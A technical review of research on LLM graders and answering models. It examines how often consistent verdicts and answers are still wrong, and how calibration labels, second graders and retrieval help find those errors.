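Zarei and colleagues also found few cycles after removing verdicts that depended on order. Among sets of three summaries where the same summary won each comparison in both orders, at most 1.7% contained a cycle. But only 117 to 365 of the 800 sets met this condition, depending on the grader and prompt layout.

A transitive grader can still be wrong about every pair. If the true ranking is A, B, C and the grader ranks them C, B, A, it reverses all three pairs without producing a cycle. A grader that always prefers the longer response never produces a cycle either, because lengths form a consistent ranking.

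Consistency across the lines of a rubric has a similar weakness. Zhu measured it with KR-20, a standard coefficient of internal consistency that is higher when the lines rank responses more alike. It was 0.522 for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 0.523 for verdicts with no errors. The same number of independent errors would have lowered it to about 0.47. Because the grader's errors clustered, KR-20 partly counted them as real differences between responses.

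### Training graders to be consistent

Developers can train a grader to give the same verdict whichever order two responses appear in. If the reward depended only on this agreement, a grader that always picked the longer response would earn the maximum reward. This training can therefore remove the disagreement that a swap test detects without correcting the faulty judgement that caused it.

The effect on accuracy depends on which verdict the grader learns to give on pairs where its verdict used to reverse. On such a pair, exactly one of the two orders gives the right verdict, so reversing the order does not by itself reduce accuracy, as *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) notes. Average accuracy is the share of pairs that are right in both orders plus half the share that reverse. The table shows an invented grader before training and three possible results of training that removes every reversal.

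| | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Reversed | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 10% | 40% | 70% |
| Reversals settled at random | 70% | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| Reversals all settled correctly | 90% | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| Reversals all settled wrongly | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

In the second row, training leaves average accuracy unchanged but triples the share of errors that a swap test cannot detect. The share of pairs that the grader judges correctly in both orders still rises from 50% to 70%. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) calls this share consistent accuracy and uses it to score trained graders. It is stricter than agreement between orders because a consistent error counts against the grader. But developers should report average accuracy beside it, or they may mistake a gain in consistency for better judgement.

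In practice, developers usually reward correctness too. *MJ1* (2026), which describes a grader for images and text, says that an earlier system, J1, rewarded a grader only when its verdict was correct in both orders. MJ1 rewards both correctness and consistency. Its training skips items on which every sampled verdict in the original order is wrong. This stops the grader from earning rewards for format alone, but the grader also learns nothing from the items it gets wrong most consistently. Any reward for correctness also depends on the labels, so if the people who wrote them favoured long responses, the grader can learn to do the same.

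Training often makes graders less sensitive to order. Feng and colleagues compared six trained graders with the models they came from. Swap disagreement fell by 21% to 35% for five graders and rose by 10% for the sixth. The researchers attribute the rise to biases in that grader's training data. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that its grader, which was trained with responses in randomised order, stayed stable when the order changed, whereas another trained grader's result on one benchmark moved by 46.2 points.

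Evidence that accuracy improves as a result is weaker. *JudgePanel* (2026) reports the best consistency and the best accuracy across both orders on all four benchmarks, but its training combined several rewards, so the gain in accuracy may not come from consistency. Another trained grader in the same comparison, CompassJudger2-7B, gave the same verdict in both orders on 72.4% of pairs in one benchmark but was right in both on only 34.9%, so about half of its consistent verdicts were wrong.

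More accurate graders tend to be more consistent. Across eight graders, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found a correlation of −0.96 between accuracy and the swap disagreement rate on one benchmark. Feng and colleagues found a similar pattern across 13 models, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between swap disagreement and error rate. But a more capable model may be both more accurate and more consistent, so these correlations do not show that making a grader more consistent would make it more accurate.

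Lukassen and colleagues provide a more direct comparison, although their work did not involve training. When they averaged each typed decision model's probabilities over both orders, accuracy changed by −0.2 to +3.8 percentage points.

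## How often consistent answers and grades are wrong

Errors that both checks miss would matter little if they were rare. Most attempts to count them use question-answering models, because an answer key shows which consistent answers are wrong.

These counts apply to graders only if grading errors have causes similar to those of answering errors. This is plausible for factual questions, because a model that always gives the same wrong answer will probably also mark that answer correct when another model gives it. *Do Before You Judge* found that graders are more accurate on questions they can answer themselves. The assumption is less plausible for taste or style, where a consistent error would be a lasting preference that people do not share.

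The rates also depend on how hard the task is for the model and how many answers it can choose from. Four calls to a grader that picks between two responses at random will all agree 12.5% of the time, while four calls to a model that picks at random among 20 answers will all agree about once in 8,000 tests. Random errors are therefore more likely to look consistent in a short repeat test of a grader than in one of a model with many possible answers.

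### Wrong answers that survive 15 more samples

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared a model's answer at temperature 0 with 15 more sampled at temperature 0.5. They counted a wrong first answer as a consistent error only if all 16 answers meant the same thing, and as an inconsistent error otherwise.

Nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, were tested on science and trivia questions. The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many consistent errors, or slightly more, so consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes. Even the largest of these models is much weaker than current ones, so the trend may not have continued.

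Tan and colleagues then tested how well four methods separate right answers from each kind of error. The table shows the AUROC averaged over four models and two sets of questions.

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| A classifier trained on the model's internal activations | 0.91 | 0.81 |

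Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 on consistent ones. This drop follows almost directly from the definition, because semantic entropy measures variation and the researchers selected consistent errors for not varying. The average on consistent errors is below 0.5 because some right answers vary, and these look more uncertain than wrong answers that never change.

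The other three rows are more informative, because those methods do not compare samples. These methods also did worse on consistent errors, which suggests that the model shows fewer signs of doubt about those errors in general. The classifier held up best, but it needs labelled training examples and access to the model's internals.

The number of consistent errors also depends on the temperature. Suppose a model answers with a single token and gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time at temperature 1. All 15 samples would then match 21% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the model would give that answer 98.8% of the time, and all 15 would match 83% of the time.

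### Highly consistent answers from GPT-4.1

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected from three GPT-4.1 models. Each participant sampled 50 answers per question at temperature 1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level, four-option science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers.

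Self-consistency is the share of the 50 answers that matched the most common one. Its rank correlation with whether that answer was right was positive but modest, ranging from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA and from 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME. The table gives more detail on the GPQA results. Its last column is approximate because it is calculated from the rounded figures in the other columns.

| Model on GPQA | Error rate of the majority answer | Share of results with at least 80% agreement | Error rate among these | Error rate among the rest |
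|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 62% | 36% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 42% | 59% | 28% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% | 65% |

GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of these models, but its consistency was the least useful sign that an answer was correct. Keeping only answers with at least 80% agreement would have lowered its error rate from 52% to 48%, and about 70% of its errors would have passed the filter. With step-by-step reasoning, the same filter would have lowered GPT-4.1 mini's error rate from 42% to 28%.

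GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and lacks the built-in reasoning of newer models, so the 48% figure should not be applied to current models. Ding also ran a small check on three newer Claude models, with ten answers to each of 48 GPQA questions. Among answers with at least 80% agreement, 43% were wrong for Claude Haiku 4.5, 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. With so few questions, these rates are imprecise. Some apparent errors may also be mistakes in the answer key, since a few GPQA questions look ambiguous or mislabelled.

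Ding also reordered the options on 48 questions, sampling 50 answers in the original order and 50 in each of two random orders. The majority answer had the same content in all three orders on only 35% of questions for GPT-4.1 mini and 56% for GPT-4.1. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time, whatever it contained, compared with 25% if they chose all options equally often.

Accuracy fell after the answer options were shuffled, from 50% to 29% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1, though with only 48 questions the confidence intervals overlap. Part of the agreement on GPQA therefore reflects the position of the options, just as a grader's consistent verdicts can reflect position bias.

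### A fixed preference for one wrong answer

The simplest explanation for strong agreement on a wrong answer is that the model favors that answer and each sample is drawn independently from the same fixed probabilities. Suppose a model gives the right option 20% of the time, one wrong option 70% of the time and each of the other two 5%. The most common answer in fifty samples will be wrong, with about 70% agreement. If the wrong answers were spread evenly over the three wrong options, a wrong answer that got the most votes would have only about a third of them.

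In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on Ding's data. For each set of 50 samples with a wrong majority, they used the other sets collected on the same question to estimate how likely the model was to give each answer. They then simulated independent draws from those probabilities and compared the simulated agreement with the real agreement.

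Fixed preferences reproduced 81% to 93% of the observed agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. The participants' use of their own prompts may explain the rest, because different prompts can favour different wrong answers. When the researchers let the preferences vary between sets of samples, the simulation produced more agreement on AIME than there was in the real data.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues also sampled five open-weight models, using the same procedure for all five. Fixed preferences reproduced nearly all of the agreement in those samples. The GPT-4.1 data came from a different procedure, so comparing them with the open-weight results cannot show whether the models themselves differ.

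If this explanation is right, drawing more samples from the same prompt only measures the preference more precisely. The analysis does not show where the preference comes from. It could come from a common misconception in the training data, a misleading option or a faulty answer key.

### Newer models on finance questions

In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer 200 questions from each of four sets: two levels of an exam for financial analysts, an exam for market technicians, and FinQA, which requires calculations from financial tables. Despite the paper's title, the models did not grade answers.

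They altered each question in up to ten ways, such as reordering the options, paraphrasing, translating or adding irrelevant text, and made three variants of each kind. For each kind, they compared the answer to the original question with the answers to the three variants. Their consistency score is 1 when all four answers agree and 0 when all four differ, and they counted a score of at least 0.8 as consistent.

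| | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Inconsistent | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |
| All | 21,156 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

The researchers' table shows that inconsistent answers were almost six times as likely to be wrong as consistent ones. The researchers emphasise that 60% of the errors (1,213 of 2,014) were consistent, but 90% of all answers were consistent, so about 90% of the errors would have been too if consistency had no connection with correctness. Discarding inconsistent answers would have cut the error rate by a third, from 8.7% to 5.8%, but most of the errors would have remained.

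When the researchers reordered the options, the change most like a swap test, 4.4% of GPT-5.5's results and 5.3% of Claude Opus 4.5's were both consistent and wrong. When they repeated the question with varied instructions for reasoning, the change most like a repeat test, the figures were 4.9% and 5.0%.

Four matching answers are weaker evidence of consistency than Tan and colleagues' 16 or Ding's 50. A model that gives a different answer up to 53% of the time could plausibly produce four matches, so more samples would probably have turned up different answers for some of the 1,213 errors. The 23,170 results are also far from independent, because they come from only 800 questions.

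Zhang, Gondara and Novikova argue that the problem is structural because changing the threshold made little difference. As they raised the threshold from 0.50 to 1.00, the share of results that were consistent and wrong fell only from 7.2% to 5.05%, and the curve flattened at 0.6. For multiple-choice questions, however, the flattening follows from the scoring formula. With four answers, one differing answer lowers the score to 0.59, so any threshold from 0.6 to 1 requires all four to match.

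The formula also affects their finding that 77.7% of the consistent errors were identical wrong answers in every variant. On multiple-choice questions, a consistent error has to be identical. The number of consistent errors that were not identical, 271, is exactly the number that came from FinQA, where a model can write the same value in different ways.

### Steady graders with inaccurate scores

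Direct evidence on graders is scarcer and mostly concerns scores rather than pairwise verdicts. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) set the hypotheses and the rules for testing them before collecting data. Sunkavalli then had 12 graders score student essays three times each at temperature 0.7. The essays included 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000.

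On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored the ENEM essays 30 points above the human scores, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below. The human scores came from essay-correction websites that did not identify the raters, so they are an imperfect standard. But two graders whose averages differ by 219 points can't both be right. Their scores correlated almost equally with the human scores (0.50 and 0.53), because a constant difference does not affect a correlation.

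Sunkavalli also divided the variance in the ENEM scores by source.

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays on the same topic | 56.7% |
| Some graders are harsher overall | 16.7% |
| Graders disagree about particular essays | 14.3% |
| Repeated calls to one grader differ | 7.8% |
| Essay topic | 3.5% |
| Graders differ in harshness by topic | 1.0% |

Repeated calls reduce only the 7.8% that comes from noise in a single call. That noise had a standard deviation of about 43 points, and averaging three calls would lower it to 25. The three kinds of difference between graders had a combined standard deviation of about 88 points, which no number of repeats would reduce.

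By a common standard, a grader is reliable if differences between essays account for at least 80% of the variance in its scores. Nine graders met this standard with a single call and the other three with two, but the graders were much less accurate than they were reliable. Even after averaging three calls, Claude Sonnet 4.6's typical error was 243 points, and its constant harshness accounted for about 60% of the squared error.

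A second collection had a better human benchmark. It consisted of English essays that two trained people had scored independently, and the two people's average scores differed by about 1% of the scale. All 11 automated graders tested on these essays scored them lower than the people did, and the gap between the harshest and most lenient grader was 15% to 33% of the scale, depending on the essay set. After three calls, the most accurate grader was closer to the human scores than the two people were to each other on only one of the four sets.

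Much of the variation between repeats came from the chosen temperature. Sunkavalli compared the results with scores at temperature 0 and attributes 38% to 100% of the variation to the setting of 0.7, depending on the grader. Average harshness changed by no more than 9 points. Lowering the temperature would therefore have made the scores steadier but left the bias nearly the same.

A new model version can change the bias without making the scores less repeatable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the ENEM essays an average of 133 points lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5, yet both versions met the reliability standard with a single call. A repeat test on either version alone would not have revealed the difference.

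Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found an even larger gap between consistency and accuracy in two small open-weight graders. Each grader scored 300 responses three times on a scale from 0 to 100, and nine people scored the same responses.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three calls | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
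| Average distance from the human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average bias | +23.0 points | +9.5 points |

The more consistent automated grader was less accurate, though two are too few to show a trend. Disagreement among the human graders explains little of the gap, because their scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967. On mathematics questions, Llama 3 8B's scores barely correlated with the human scores (0.03).

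Both graders are old, and the responses came from GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters that writes much worse than current models. If most of its responses were poor, the narrow range of quality would lower the correlations, but it would not explain why both graders scored the responses too high.

### Evidence that consistency tracks accuracy

Other studies find that consistency is a useful guide to correctness. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) tests the assumption behind methods such as semantic entropy. The most practical form of the hypothesis is that a right answer resembles a model's other answers to the same question more than a wrong answer does. An evaluator can use this form without knowing which answers are right.

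The researchers drew 30 answers per question at six temperatures, using eight datasets that covered question answering, summarising and writing database queries. They measured similarity mainly by word overlap. In all eight datasets, right answers were on average more similar to the other answers than wrong ones were.

They then used each answer's average similarity to the others as a confidence score. Its AUROC was 0.80 to 0.85 on two sets of questions and 0.74 to 0.76 on database queries, depending on the type of average. Token probabilities did worse, with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.75 on the questions and 0.62 on the queries.

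These tests show a tendency across many questions, which can be much weaker for a single question. On one question set, the researchers had to pool about five questions per group before the difference was statistically significant in 60% of the groups. They also used word overlap to judge whether answers and summaries were right, which could inflate the link between similarity and correctness. They judged the database queries by running them, which avoids this problem.

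The effect was weaker on two of the three query datasets for a model with extra training on that task. Xiao and colleagues suggest that such training may make wrong answers vary less. If the same happens when developers train a model to grade, consistency would be a poorer guide to correctness for specialised graders than for general-purpose ones. All the models in the study are at least two years old, and the study did not use any of them as graders.

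Ding's data also offer some support. On 50 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 mini's self-consistency correlated with correctness at 0.31, compared with 0.21 for its stated confidence and 0.19 for its probability that the answer was true. The differences are within the margin of error, but they suggest that self-consistency is no worse than other signals that take little compute. Self-consistency also helps an evaluator decide how many samples to draw. Stopping once the answers had settled used 60% fewer samples with no loss of accuracy.

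Feng and colleagues provide the strongest evidence from grading itself. Their swap and ranking tests form a benchmark, SAGE, that ranks graders on 650 questions without human labels. Each question has six answers, which come from six models of very different ability in the easy version and from a single model in the hard version.

Feng and colleagues checked whether these scores reflect accuracy by comparing them with error rates on two labelled benchmarks. The correlation of 0.89 mentioned earlier came from RewardBench 2. It was about 0.80 on a part of LLMBar in which the worse response is designed to look attractive. The LLMBar result is more surprising, because a grader that judges by appearance could be perfectly consistent on those items while choosing the worse response.

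With only 13 graders, a correlation of 0.80 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.95. The graders ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ranking models that differ so much is easier than choosing between two similar ones. Part of the correlation also comes from the arithmetic link between reversals and errors.

Feng and colleagues argue that human labels are not a reliable standard either. When 20 people with graduate-level education compared answers to 50 questions, their verdicts on the two orders conflicted for 14.5% of the easy pairs and 33.2% of the hard ones. But different people judged each order, so these figures include ordinary disagreement. Tiwari's nine annotators agreed far more closely, perhaps because bad responses from GPT-2 are easier to recognise.

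### How both sets of results can hold

The favourable studies test whether consistent answers are right more often than inconsistent ones, while the critical studies measure how many errors are consistent. In the finance data, consistent answers were clearly right more often, but many of the errors were also consistent because so many of the answers were.

AUROC figures can hide the same pattern. AUROC is an average over wrong answers, so the overall figure for a dataset with both consistent and inconsistent errors is a weighted average of the figures for each kind. Tan and colleagues' averages for semantic entropy were 0.88 for inconsistent errors and 0.46 for consistent ones. With those averages, the overall AUROC would be 0.78 if a quarter of the errors were consistent, 0.67 if half were and 0.57 if three-quarters were. A score near 0.8, such as Farquhar and colleagues reported, is therefore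 possible even if the method can't detect a large minority of errors.

SAGE reports correlations across graders, but an evaluator who filters verdicts compares items within one grader. The hypothetical graders below show that one grader can be more consistent and more accurate than another even though the checks miss a larger share of its errors.

| | Weaker grader | Stronger grader |
|---|---|---|
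| Share of verdicts that are consistent | 60% | 95% |
| Error rate among consistent verdicts | 10% | 4% |
| Error rate among inconsistent verdicts | 40% | 30% |
| Overall error rate | 22% | 5.3% |
| Share of errors that are consistent | 27% | 72% |

A label-free benchmark would rank the stronger grader first. Inconsistency is also a better sign of error in the stronger grader, whose inconsistent verdicts are 7.5 times as likely to be wrong as its consistent ones, compared with 4 times for the weaker grader. But if people reviewed every inconsistent verdict and corrected the mistakes, they would remove 73% of the weaker grader's errors and only 28% of the stronger one's.

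## Using labelled examples and other graders to find consistent errors

People who review only inconsistent verdicts miss the consistent errors, which made up 72% of the stronger grader's errors in the last example. To find them, an evaluator needs information from outside the grader, such as trusted labels, a second grader's verdicts or a source that contains the right answer.

### Selective grading

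In selective grading, the evaluator accepts verdicts whose uncertainty score is below a threshold and sends the rest to people or to a stronger grader. A lower threshold usually lets fewer errors through but reduces coverage, the share of verdicts accepted. The threshold is hard to choose because an entropy of, say, 0.3 bits does not correspond to any fixed error rate. The evaluator can use a calibration set, whose items have trusted labels, to measure how often the grader is wrong below each possible threshold.

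Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, arranged several graders in a cascade. The cheapest grader compares each pair first. If its confidence is high enough, the evaluator keeps its verdict. Otherwise, a stronger grader compares the pair. If even the strongest is not confident enough, the pair gets no verdict. The simulated annotators method described earlier estimates each grader's confidence.

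To set a threshold, the method starts with the strictest value and relaxes it step by step. At each step it counts the accepted verdicts that disagree with human labels, then calculates the highest true error rate plausible given that count. It stops before this upper bound exceeds the target. With 100 accepted verdicts, a 10% target and 90% confidence, the method allows at most five errors.

Jung and colleagues tested the cascade on pairs of summaries, using 500 labelled pairs for calibration and aiming for 90% agreement with people. The cascade reached that target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data, in line with the 90% confidence they had chosen, and covered 55.7% of pairs. Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, the two cheaper graders, supplied more than half of the accepted verdicts. When GPT-4 was used alone and its verdicts were accepted whenever its confidence was at least 0.9, it reached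 the target in only 42.0% of splits.

### The SCOPE calibration rule

SCOPE, by Badshah and colleagues, combines bidirectional preference entropy, the order-averaged score described earlier, with a simpler calibration rule. For a 10% error target, it works as follows:

1. Grade every labelled pair in both orders and compute its entropy.
2. For each possible threshold, find the labelled pairs whose entropy is at or below it.
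3. Count −0.1 for each of these verdicts that matches its label and +0.9 for each that does not.
4. Allow the threshold only if the total is −1 or lower.
5. Use the highest allowed threshold, or accept nothing if there is none.

In symbols, the condition is

Σ (Eᵢ − α) ≤ −1,

where the sum runs over the accepted verdicts, Eᵢ is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one, and α is the target error rate. With 100 accepted verdicts, nine errors give 8.1 − 9.1 = −1, so the threshold passes. Ten errors give 9 − 9 = 0, and it fails. No threshold can pass with fewer than ten accepted verdicts, even if all are right. The required total is −1 instead of 0 to leave room for the next, unlabelled pair, which could add at most 0.9.

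Badshah and colleagues calibrated the rule on 1,000 labelled pairs and tested it on another 1,000, repeating this for 1,000 random splits. The ranges in the table cover four open-weight graders, except on JudgeBench, where they cover only the two smallest.

| Source of pairs | Error rate with every verdict accepted | Coverage at a 10% target | Error rate among accepted verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
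| RewardBench | 12–24% | 59–98% | 9.8–9.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 20–25% | 43–58% | 9.7–9.9% |
| MT-Bench | 22–27% | 25–54% | 9.7–9.9% |
| JudgeBench | 40% | 2–11% | 5.2–5.9% |

The average error rate stayed below the target throughout, but on JudgeBench people would still have had to grade about nine in ten pairs. Fewer labels are often enough. For Llama 3.1 70B on MT-Bench, for example, coverage was 36% with 50 labelled pairs, 50% with 200 and 55% with 1,000.

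The rule covered more of MT-Bench than Jung and colleagues' threshold test, which covered 17% to 23%. But the threshold test used a coarser measure of confidence and gives a stronger guarantee about each calibration, so the comparison does not show which is better.

### Why labels expose consistent errors

A wrong verdict adds 0.9 to the total, however consistent it is. The grader that always picks the longer response is right on 60% of pairs and has an entropy of 0 on every pair, so any rule based only on consistency would accept all its verdicts. With 500 labelled pairs, its 200 errors add 180 and its 300 correct verdicts subtract 30, for a total of +150. Because all the pairs have the same entropy, SCOPE can't use a stricter threshold to accept only some of the verdicts, so it accepts none.

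The rule limits how many errors it accepts but does not identify them. Its outcome depends heavily on the target, as the finance questions studied by Zhang and colleagues show. Their models answered questions rather than giving verdicts, but the same arithmetic applies. Overall, 8.7% of the answers were wrong, so at a 10% target the rule would accept every answer, including all 1,213 consistent errors. At a 5% target it would accept none, because at least 5.6% of even the perfectly consistent answers were wrong.

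### Limits of the guarantee

Badshah and colleagues state that the error rate among accepted verdicts is at most the target when averaged over calibration sets and new pairs, but the rate for a single calibration can be higher. When they applied the rule to Skywork-Critic, a model trained for grading, the error rate on MT-Bench averaged 9.8% across splits with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which means that many individual splits exceeded 10%.

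Even the average can exceed the target if the uncertainty score doesn't help predict errors. Suppose 15% of a grader's verdicts are wrong and its entropy is unrelated to its errors. The ten labelled verdicts with the lowest entropy then have about a 20% chance (0.85¹⁰) of all being right, and if they are, the rule will set a threshold. About 15% of the new verdicts it accepts will still be wrong. The proof is flawed because it assumes the labelled pairs are interchangeable with a new pair even after they have determined the threshold. The rule probably worked in the tests because entropy did help predict errors. An evaluator can estimate the error rate more reliably by choosing the threshold with one labelled set and measuring errors on another.

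New pairs must also resemble the labelled ones. When Badshah and colleagues calibrated on RewardBench and tested on the harder MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena pairs, the error rate rose to between 15% and 20%. Calibrating on either of the harder sets and testing on RewardBench lowered the error rate to between 3.5% and 6.7%, but coverage was lower than necessary.

Random mistakes in the labels make the rule stricter, because most accepted verdicts are right, so a flipped label usually makes a right verdict look wrong. When Badshah and colleagues flipped 10% of the calibration labels, coverage for Llama 3.1 70B on RewardBench fell from 93% to 14%. Mistakes that the labellers share with the grader make the rule more lenient. If both favour longer responses, for example, the grader's errors from that bias count as correct.

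For some tasks, one person's label isn't enough to tell whether the grader is wrong, because people disagree about the right score. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) re-examined human ratings of code summaries, code readability and commit messages (descriptions of code changes). Depending on the dataset and criterion, people disagreed strongly on 3% to 50% of items. On nearly half of the commit messages, six raters' scores differed by at least two points on a scale from 0 to 4.

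Contested items can also make a grader look better than people. Selecting items that people disagreed on automatically lowers their measured agreement with one another, but not necessarily the grader's agreement with them. He and colleagues partly corrected for this by comparing each grader with a person whose ratings they had left out of the reference label. Across all items, the best graders from the original studies agreed with the reference less than that person did.

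### How often two models share an error

A second grader is less expensive than human labels, but it helps only if it gets different items wrong. Two studies of question answering seem to disagree about how often it does. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5 14B's consistent errors. Zhang and colleagues found 159 items that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both consistently got wrong, about 3.5 times the 45 expected by chance. Each item is one question with one kind of alteration, so the same question can count more than once.

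Both can be true because the first figure is a share of one model's errors and the second is a ratio to chance. Suppose the second model is consistently wrong on 3% of all questions. If its errors were independent of the first model's, it would repeat about 3% of the first model's consistent errors. An overlap of 9.6% would be more than three times that, but the second model would avoid about 90% of those errors.

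The overlap in the finance data was also much larger in absolute terms. Each model was consistently wrong on about 5% of the items, or roughly 225 of the 4,264 that both answered. They shared 159 of these errors, an overlap of about 70%. The ratio of 3.5 probably understates the connection, because the 45 shared errors expected by chance seem to include errors of every kind. Chance would produce only about 12 shared consistent errors.

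Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. Most of the finance questions were multiple-choice, so both models could choose the same tempting wrong option. Zhang and colleagues compared only four answers per item and did not always require them to be identical, while Tan and colleagues required 16 answers with the same meaning. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are also much stronger than the models in the other study, and the errors that strong models still make may come from unusually difficult questions or faulty answer keys.

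Disagreement between two graders could expose up to 90% of the first one's consistent errors if the overlap is 10%, but at most 30% if the overlap is 70%. Overlap also limits majority voting. If three graders are each wrong on 10% of pairs and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 2.8%. If all three share the same errors on 7% of pairs and their other errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 7.3%, and all three graders agree on nearly all of those errors.

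Tan and colleagues also had a second model read the first model's answer instead of giving its own. They trained a classifier on the second model's internal activations and combined its output with that of a similar classifier for the first model. The average AUROC for detecting consistent errors rose from 0.81 to 0.86. When they trained the classifiers on one set of questions and tested them on another, it rose from 0.75 to 0.83. The method needs labelled training examples and access to both models' internals.

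### Panels of graders

Evidence from grading tasks is less encouraging about using a second grader. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two typed decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three inexpensive language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). All five applied the same rubric criteria to responses from seven benchmarks with human labels.

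For each decision model, the researchers took the 84 errors it was most confident about, 12 from each of seven test sets. The language models gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts on Jev's errors and 86.5% on the Decider's. If the errors had been independent, these rates would have been about 50% and 48%, based on how often each language model gave that answer to other responses with the same criterion and label. More expensive models from the same three companies still repeated the errors at rates of 94.8% and 79.8%.

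Some of these shared errors may come from the labels or the rubrics. In the test sets with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items the raters disagreed on. Rao and Callison-Burch also suggest that the raters followed conventions missing from the written criteria. If so, rewriting the rubric would help more than adding a grader.

Shared errors also limit the accuracy of cascades. A cascade is more accurate than its stronger grader only if the first grader keeps correct verdicts on cases the stronger one would have got wrong. With the inexpensive language models as the second stage, no cascade beat the best single grader by more than 2.7 points, even when the researchers chose the threshold using the test data. On most test sets, however, cascades matched the best language model at less than half its cost. Majority votes were never clearly more accurate than the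 best single grader.

A panel of graders provides more information than its votes. Ba and colleagues' risk score also measures how far the graders' probabilities shift when conditions change. They tested it on items where at least 80% of the graders agreed, and on all five benchmarks it separated wrong panel verdicts from right ones better than four simpler measures did. The score can therefore help an evaluator decide which near-unanimous verdicts to review first.

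But the score cannot replace labels. A panel of 17 graders disagreed with the human label on 34% of Chatbot Arena items, and on 19.5% of the half with the lowest risk scores. Some of those labels probably reflect one user's taste. Ba and colleagues warn that a low score does not guarantee a correct verdict when graders share systematic errors.

### Reference answers and retrieval

A second grader can only signal that a verdict may be wrong, but a reference answer or relevant document can also correct it by supplying a fact the grader lacks. Zhang and colleagues describe a study by Krumdick and others in which graders without reference answers agreed with finance experts mainly on questions the graders could answer themselves. Such graders are therefore least useful on questions they cannot answer, where they are most likely to make consistent errors.

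An evaluator can include a reference answer in every grading prompt, so the reference can influence confident verdicts as well as uncertain ones. The same reference works for every model's response to a question, whereas a label usually covers only one response or pair of responses. But a wrong reference can cause the same error in every verdict on that question, and on open-ended tasks a single reference may lead the grader to reject good alternatives.

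Retrieval helps when nobody has written a reference answer. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah and colleagues had graders decide whether answers to factual questions were correct. If a verdict was too uncertain, the system searched the web for the question, added the top three results to the prompt and asked the grader again. If the second verdict was also too uncertain, it gave none. At a 20% error target, retrieval raised coverage from 7% to 82% for Qwen3 8B on one set of questions, and from 40% to 85% for Llama 3.1 8B on another.

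This design runs fewer searches but misses confident errors, because it searches only when a verdict is uncertain. An evaluator can check for such errors by also running the search on a random sample of confident verdicts and counting how many change. Another weakness is that a Qwen model produced the labels in the main tests by comparing answers with references. Three of the four graders were also Qwen models, so some mistakes they shared with the labelling model may have been counted as correct.

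### A plan for 1,000 pairs

Suppose an evaluator wants to compare two models on 1,000 pairs of responses, with no ties allowed, and can get labels for about a third of them. The evaluator decides in advance to accept a verdict only if the grader picks the same response in both orders. The grader does so on 850 pairs, and its choice changes with the order on the other 150.

| Step | Pairs | Grader calls | Human labels |
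|---|---|---|---|
| Grade every pair in both orders | 1,000 | 2,000 | – |
| Make four more calls in each order on the disputed pairs | 150 | 1,200 | – |
| Do the same on randomly chosen agreed pairs | 50 | 400 | – |
| Have people label every disputed pair | 150 | – | 150 |
| Have people label randomly chosen agreed pairs | 200 | – | 200 |
| Run a second grader in both orders on those 200 | 200 | 400 | – |
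| Total | | 4,000 | 350 |

The repeats show whether each dispute comes from position bias or from random variation in the grader's verdicts. The 50 agreed pairs show how much the verdicts vary when the first swap revealed no problem.

At least two people should label each pair without seeing the grader's verdict or each other's labels, and a third should settle any disagreement. The 200 agreed pairs must be a random sample, because if the evaluator picks pairs that look suspicious, the grader's error rate on them will not apply to the other 650.

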